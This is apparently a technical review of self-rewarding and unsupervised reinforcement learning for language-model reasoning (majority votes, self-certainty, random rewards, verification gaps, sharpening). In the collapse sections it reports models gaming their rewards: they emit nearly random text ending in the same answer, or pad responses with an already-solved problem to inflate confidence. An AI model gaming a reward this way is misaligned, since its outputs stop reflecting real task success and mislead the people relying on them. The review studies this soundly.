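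The best-known result is a 211% improvement on AIME, from 12.9% to 40.2%, or about eight more problems solved. The trained models also did better than a majority vote by the untrained ones. On AMC, a single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right over 20 percentage points more often than a vote over 16 answers from the untrained model.

Some of these gains probably come from very weak starting points. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a lower score than it got on the next three levels of difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. The original model was probably rambling or failing to finish, so training may have partly taught it when to stop.

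That explanation is less convincing for a Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, its AIME score rose from 51.7% to 69.2%, a gain of about five problems.

### When the most common answer is wrong

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how a vote changes a model's answers. Suppose the most common answer to a question has probability p. If training ran to completion with that answer as the label, its new probability would be

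p′ = pm / (pm + 1 − p),

where m = e^(1/β) and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The other answers shrink in proportion. Actual training goes only part of the way before taking a new vote.

In the next table, m is 2, one answer starts with 40% of the samples, and three others start with 20% each. The middle column shows the model's accuracy if the 40% answer is right, and the last column shows it if one of the 20% answers is right.

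| Rounds of training | Accuracy if the leading answer is right | Accuracy if the leading answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 57% | 14% |
| 2 | 73% | 9% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% |
| 4 | 91% | 3% |

The model's agreement with itself rises from 40% to 91% in both cases, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Accuracy across a set of questions improves only if the gains on the first kind outweigh the losses on the second.

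A vote can also pick the wrong label by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from cases where the model's most common answer is wrong. In the example above, with ties broken at random, a vote over four samples would pick the 40% answer only about 49% of the time, and a vote over 64 samples would pick it roughly 95% of the time.

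Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong labels do less harm than one might expect. On AIME 2024, the first votes gave the right answer to only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label, so they correctly received no reward.

The 92% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most rewards can be correct even when every positive one goes to a wrong answer. Suppose 17 of 100 responses give the same wrong answer, 5 give the right one, and the other 78 give scattered wrong answers. The 78 correctly get no positive reward, but the 17 all get one.

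Later methods are designed to limit this problem. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, which can stop a common wrong answer from winning the vote but adds outside information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards every answer except the most common one, which is often wrong on hard questions.

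### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, developed, uses the model's confidence as the only reward. At each token, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The average over a response is called self-certainty:

(1/T) Σₜ KL( U ‖ pₜ ),

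where T is the number of tokens in the response, U is the uniform distribution and pₜ is the model's distribution at token t. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08.

The model writes several responses to each question, and the training algorithm, GRPO, makes those with above-average self-certainty for the group more likely. Unlike a vote, this method scores the whole response and doesn't need a final answer that software can extract and compare, so it can be used for code and essays. A related method rewards low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about each next token.

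Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 MATH training problems with different rewards. CRUXEval tests how well a model predicts the output of a short program.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

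Zhao and colleagues describe Intuitor as matching training with the answer key on mathematics, though it scored 2 to 3 points lower with this model. It did much better on code, even though the training problems were all mathematical. They credit the Intuitor-trained model's reasoning before it writes a program. Better instruction-following probably helped too, since in one of their examples the model trained with the answer key returned only the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE".

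The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B raised its GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1% just by learning to respond properly. At first, it mostly produced repetitive nonsense in the chat format.

A confidence reward does not require the answer to be right. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a similar method that rewards responses to which the model already assigns high probability. These guarantees concern the model's consistency with its own preferences, which may be mistaken.

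### Collapse after longer training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 of its own responses and tested it on other problems. At its peak, the model scored about twice as high as before training. When trained on MATH or old AIME problems, it peaked as high as a model trained with the answer key.

On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, the two methods performed similarly at first. After 400 to 600 steps, accuracy with the vote began to fall while the reward for agreement jumped. Training with the answer key kept improving the model. The model trained with the vote had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward, because all 32 responses to a question earn full marks if they all end in the same answer, such as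 "1".

He and colleagues found that each kind of reward failed in its own way. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO with five of them:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token response has a probability of 35% and a 100-token response only 0.003%.
- Two entropy rewards led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.
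- Self-certainty and majority votes lasted longer, but accuracy still declined eventually.

Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Intuitor's main results come from about one pass. Zhao and colleagues also tried two passes with Qwen2.5-3B, and accuracy held steady with self-certainty but declined with entropy. Their results are good evidence that training on confidence can work for a short run, but not that a model can keep improving this way.

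A collapsed model may still be able to reason. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after majority-vote training collapsed on mathematics, scores on programming and general knowledge stayed about the same. The model had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final box, but its reasoning was mostly intact. When training with confidence or entropy rewards collapsed, the programming and general knowledge scores did fall.

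Because accuracy rises and then falls, the reported gain depends on when training stops. Shafayat and colleagues could find a good stopping point with 1% of the DAPO problems, but they needed the correct answers to them. Researchers who choose the best version of a model by benchmark score also rely on an answer key, even if the reward doesn't use one.

### What delays or prevents it

Stability depends heavily on the size of the training set. When He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B for 600 steps, it remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. On a small set, the model soon settles on an answer to each question, and the rewards then no longer push it to change. This helps explain why TTRL works on 30 AIME problems, but it also makes those results weak evidence for what happens when training on a large collection.

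Easier problems also help. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of DAPO where the model's votes were most decisive, which they could select without an answer key. Training stayed stable for three passes and did about as well as training on all of DAPO with the answer key.

They also prevented collapse by using the starting model's majority votes as fixed labels throughout training. In Intuitor, however, accuracy collapsed when a frozen copy of the model measured self-certainty. The model learned to raise its score by adding an unrelated problem that it had already solved to its answers. Fixed labels specify one answer to each question, so a model can't match them by adding confident text.

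Some models last much longer than others before failing. In tests by He and colleagues, the raw Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model was still getting mostly correct rewards at the end. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training with an answer key.

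The task matters too. He et al. had Qwen3 models check their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24, and used the verdicts as rewards. The verdicts became less accurate around training step 200 and then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-trained 1.7B model went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to more than 80%. Checking each sum gives the model information about correctness that agreement alone can't provide.

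### Gains from random rewards

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all of its votes were wrong. Its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved, so a gain after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything true from the labels.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took this much further. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards, starting from 49.4% on MATH-500.

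| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had won the vote | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about which answers are right. The vote beat it by only 5.7 points, so most of the vote's 27.1-point gain could have come from something other than its labels.

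One likely source is the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, and it was right 61% of the time when it used code and 28% of the time when it didn't. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of answers. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

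Random rewards should cancel out on average, so Shao and colleagues looked for a bias in the training algorithm. GRPO clips each update, which limits the relative change in a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 10% probability can rise only to 12%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. This favours whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed the clipping, random rewards no longer produced a consistent gain.

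This explanation is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, lists two alternatives. The first is contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training with bad rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers. The second alternative is that strong models benefit in general and the clipping bias is too small to matter. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, the rewards without an answer key changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

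Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format made the raw Qwen models much less accurate. Random rewards added little to the instruction-trained version and eventually made Llama 3.1 8B worse. In a critique of such results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its untrained version when that version has a few worked examples in its prompt.

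### Results outside the Qwen family

When Shao and colleagues tested TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed to help Llama and OLMo. Zuo and colleagues, however, had reported a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama 3.1 8B. Their starting score was 48.6%, while Shao and colleagues measured 36.8% for the same model, so different set-ups may explain some of the conflict.

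Intuitor's gains on models other than Qwen were modest but close to those from training with an answer key. Accuracy on MATH rose from 43.6% to 47.6% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 30.2% to 37.2% for OLMo-2 7B. With the answer key, the two models reached 49.4% and 37.4%. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with random rewards, its accuracy dropped sharply, so random rewards could not replace the confidence signal in their set-up.

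Random rewards can sometimes help other model families too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 with random rewards and random tokens in place of the questions. The results depended sharply on whether the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The instruction could prompt useful behaviour that training then reinforced, even without a real question or a meaningful reward.

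## Can self-judgment teach a model anything it could not already do?

Random rewards raised some models' scores by bringing out habits the models already had, such as solving problems in code. Self-judgment may do much the same, because a model that trains on its own verdicts learns no new facts about the world. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) relate this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that self-training can't create information the model doesn't already contain.

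The usual reply is that a model can contain an answer without being able to produce it easily. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. The number determines both primes, so finding them requires a search but no outside information. Checking a guess, such as 89 and 97, takes only one multiplication. A model could guess many pairs, keep the one that passes this check, and train on it, after which it would give the factors immediately. Training would have stored the result of a long search without adding any information.

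### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's judgment could improve its output before any training takes place. A generator f answers a question x with response y with probability f(y|x). A verifier g scores each response, and a function w turns the score into a weight. The reweighted generator, f[w], gives each response a probability proportional to

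f(y|x) · w(score of y).

In the simplest case, w is 1 for responses the verifier accepts and 0 for those it rejects, so reweighting just means filtering. If J is average accuracy, the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

When f and g are the same model, the gap is the improvement available from self-judgment.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 24 correct ones and 21 wrong ones. So 24 of the 45 accepted answers, or 53%, are correct, and the gap between this and the original 30% is 23 points.

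If the model learns to reproduce this filtered mixture and the acceptance rates stay the same, a second round would raise accuracy to 75% and a third to 89%, because each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 80/30, or about 2.7.

But the rates may change between rounds. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the first round removes every wrong answer the verifier can detect. The remaining wrong answers then pass as often as the correct ones, so the second round gains nothing.

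Real verifiers seem closer to this second case. Song and colleagues had models judge the same answers 64 times, and the larger models' verdicts on most answers hardly varied. Repeated training rounds also stopped helping quickly. With Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and within four on MATH. Larger models didn't keep improving for longer than smaller ones.

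Even the first round's gain wasn't all due to judgment. The 7B and 14B models' accuracy rose by more than the gap, because fine-tuning also taught them to put their answers in the required format.

### Model size

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 responses to each question and having the model judge each one once. They used models without instruction training so that the effects of that training wouldn't be confused with the gap. They also calculated a relative gap by dividing the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement, then averaging over questions. The table shows results for Qwen1.5 on GSM8K when the model wrote a short justification before judging each response correct or incorrect.

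| Model size | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 1.6 | 4.5% |
| 4B | 50.2 | 2.4 | 8.2% |
| 7B | 53.2 | 4.1 | 14.1% |
| 14B | 63.9 | 1.8 | 7.8% |
| 32B | 70.3 | 3.1 | 15.3% |
| 72B | 74.6 | 3.6 | 21.8% |

Song and colleagues report that with some judging methods, the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute. The upward trend is clear but has exceptions, such as the 14B model here. When the models gave scores out of 10 instead of verdicts, the 7B model had a smaller relative gap than the 4B one.

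The gap in points shows no such trend. The 72B model gained slightly fewer points than the 7B model, and its relative gap was higher because it had fewer errors left to remove. That is still an achievement, since a strong model's remaining errors tend to be harder to spot. When the researchers paired different models, a stronger verifier increased the gap and a stronger generator reduced it.

A single judging prompt elicits only part of the information a model has about its answers. Qwen2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three judging methods used alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

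### When checking is no easier

An easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Checking a solution only requires looking for repeated numbers, but most models gained nothing from judging their own solutions. The main exception was Qwen2 72B, whose accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models had seen many checked mathematics solutions in pretraining but few checked Sudokus.

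Factual questions are different because a model that has never learned who won an election can't work it out by checking its answer more carefully. On 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge benchmark, filtering changed Qwen2 72B's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points from 41.5%. Song and colleagues conclude that factual questions show no significant gap. However, they judged answers here only by the probability of the word "Correct", a method that had been less reliable than written judgments on mathematics.

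More recent evidence suggests that models can recognise facts they can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones declined faster than their ability to verify them.

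Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the scores of old basketball games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time, but when judging scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If those rates also held for its own answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

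The results of Davidson and colleagues probably wouldn't hold if the model had to choose among its own answers, which they didn't test. The researchers supplied the scores, and a model's own wrong answers are likely to be harder to reject. The correct score may also never appear among its samples. The results therefore show that a gap between judging and generating answers exists for facts, but not that self-improvement can use it.

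After the researchers trained models on an updated answer to a question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A verifier that accepts both can't filter out outdated answers.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call self-improvement "sharpening" because it concentrates a model's probability on the responses it already rates most highly. The rating can be a written grade, a majority vote or a measure of confidence. Their theory uses the simplest rating, the log-probability the model assigns to the whole response.

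Choosing the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely response. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, it has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, it chooses one continuation 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. At temperature zero, the model starts with A and produces one of the 6% answers. But ten random samples have about a 99% chance of including the 36% answer, and the model can identify it by comparing the samples' probabilities.

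Training the model on responses chosen this way avoids repeating the search for every user. Once the top response has a probability above 50%, the model always produces it at temperature zero. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the original model's top response a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

This only works if the model samples the top response in the first place. Huang and colleagues measure how hard that is with a coverage coefficient,

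C = average over prompts of 1/π(y*|x),

where y* is the top response and π is the original model. If the top response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on every prompt, C is 1,000. They prove that in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can escape this limit, but their proof requires extra assumptions about the structure of the model.

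The theory assumes that responses the model rates highly tend to be good, but the top response can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption by drawing 50 responses from each of several models and keeping the most probable. This beat a single random response at temperature 1 on every combination of model and task they tried. Compared with temperature zero, a stronger baseline, it helped on some combinations and hurt on others. It could fail when the original model was weak, or when the most probable responses were short and left out useful reasoning.

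They then fine-tuned models on the selected responses. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to its original accuracy at temperature zero. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because they picked combinations that had already done well and reported the best version saved during training.

### What the guarantees cover

Huang and colleagues analysed a single stage of training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, by Fu and colleagues, extends the theory to repeated rounds. The reward is again the model's log-probability for a response, whereas *Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses written grades. In each round, the current model writes pairs of responses, and a version of DPO trains it to favour the more probable response in each pair.

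Fu and colleagues first show that one round can fail if the starting model is too uncertain. They measure uncertainty with κ₀, the same quantity as C. In the hardest cases, the failure rate after one round is at least on the order of √(κ₀/n), where n is the number of training pairs, ignoring a factor for model complexity.

Their main result concerns the model after T rounds. Failure now means that the model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which this happens is at most

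(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Here c is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its top response on any prompt in any round, and γ measures how far that response stays ahead of the runner-up. The proof assumes that both are positive and that the model can represent the ideal result of each update.

The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues argue that this explains why self-rewarding works, since the effect of a poor starting model fades. But their definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ can't be greater than 1/c. The second term therefore starts out no larger than the first, which doesn't shrink with more rounds, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A poor starting model raises the bound mainly through the first term. For example, if the starting model gives its top response a probability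 of 1% on every prompt and never becomes less certain, the brackets contain 10 + 10 after one round and approach 10 after many.

The guarantee is also weak for long responses. If the most likely token never has a probability above 90%, κ₀ is at least 37,000 for 100-token responses. For 1,000-token responses, it is more than 10^45, and no realistic number of training pairs could make the bound useful.

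Most importantly, the result doesn't involve correctness. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every question with complete confidence would never fail by this definition.

### Right more often, or on more problems?

Sharpening can make a model usually solve a problem that it previously solved once in a hundred attempts. That is a new ability for someone who asks only once, but not for someone who can generate a hundred answers and test them. A rise in pass@1 could therefore come from sharpening alone, while a rise in pass@N for large N suggests that the model can solve more problems than before.

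Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with an answer key or another automatic check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models do better with one attempt, but that the original models solve more problems when both get enough attempts. It concludes that the originals were already capable of the trained models' reasoning. If accurate rewards only make a model more reliable at what it can already do, its own less accurate judgments are unlikely to teach it anything new.

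*What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. But many such reversals may be due to chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine published models at the usual response lengths and found a statistically supported reversal in only one. That result was narrow and didn't survive a correction for multiple tests.

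Length limits can also distort the comparison, because the original models tend to write longer responses and reach the limit more often. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one original model failed to finish 31% of its responses, compared with 12% for its trained version. Yang therefore repeated the test on 1,060 problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters still fell behind their original, somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss.

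The losses came from a small minority of problems. The original 1.5B model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one version solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. Overall, training left the model stuck on a single wrong answer for each of 2% to 3% of the problems that the original could sometimes solve, but it solved many others of similar difficulty more often.

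An example shows why this hurts pass@N but not pass@1. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, which gives it a 92% chance of solving each one within 256 attempts. Training raises one success rate to 7% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 3.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

The training method may matter as much as the reward. In Yang's own experiments with a 1.5B model, four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the original at around 200 attempts and remained behind at 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that choosing problems near the limit of a model's ability often raised pass@N at both small and large N, while ordinary reinforcement learning was less reliable at 256 attempts.

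Training on a model's own judgments can lose correct answers more directly, because the verifier can reject a rare correct answer and accept a common wrong one. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 7B on its own verdicts, pass@N rose for small N but fell for large N. Pass@N at large N also fell when the much larger 72B model was the verifier, but not when they used the answer key, which suggests that wrong verdicts caused the loss.

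Majority-vote training can narrow a model's answers even more. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that this training generally raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B, but on AIME 2024 the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts fell from 35.5% to 14.9%. The declines were smaller in *ECHO* (2026), where the pass@16 of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 20.0% to 16.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem, and from 83.0% to 80.7% on MATH-500. Pass@16 rose by one point on both AMC and GPQA.

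Revision could do better than sharpening, because a model that reads its draft and a criticism of it may write something it would almost never write from the question alone. Wu and Raghunathan argue that this happens in their loop with a self-trained verifier. With a generator also trained in the loop, they found that pass@N generally rose over the first ten rounds of revision. For larger N, it eventually peaked and declined, and harder problems often took more rounds to peak.

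This is good evidence that revision doesn't have to reduce variety, but weaker evidence that it lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. After ten rounds of revision, each attempt can include up to 11 solutions, so ten attempts may contain 110. A fairer baseline for pass@10 after revision would be pass@110 without it. The training also used reference solutions and an answer key.
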